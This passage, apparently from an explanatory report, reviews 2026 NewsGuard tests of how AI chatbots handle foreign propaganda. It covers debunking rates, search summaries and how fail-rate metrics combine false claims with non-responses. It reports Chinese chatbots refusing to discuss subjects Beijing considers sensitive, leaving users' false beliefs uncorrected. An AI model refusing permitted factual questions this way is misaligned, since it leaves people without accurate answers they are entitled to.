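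A more recent test had better results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The reporter, Huo Jingnan, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and spread them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The questions differed from those of 2025, so the results don't prove that chatbots have improved.

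Refusing also has drawbacks. In August 2026, Lin and Blachez reported in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims favourable to China 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects Beijing considers sensitive. When they declined, they didn't repeat the false claim, but they also didn't correct users who already believed it.

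Chatbots have a good reason to hold back when a story is a few hours old and reliable outlets haven't checked it. They can say that they have found no reliable confirmation and explain where the claim comes from, rather than refuse to answer. NewsGuard's monthly "fail rate" adds false claims and non-responses together, so it would not show whether a developer had reduced one by increasing the other. Developers who use this kind of test should report false claims, non-responses and corrections separately, and count an accurate "nobody has confirmed this" as an answer.
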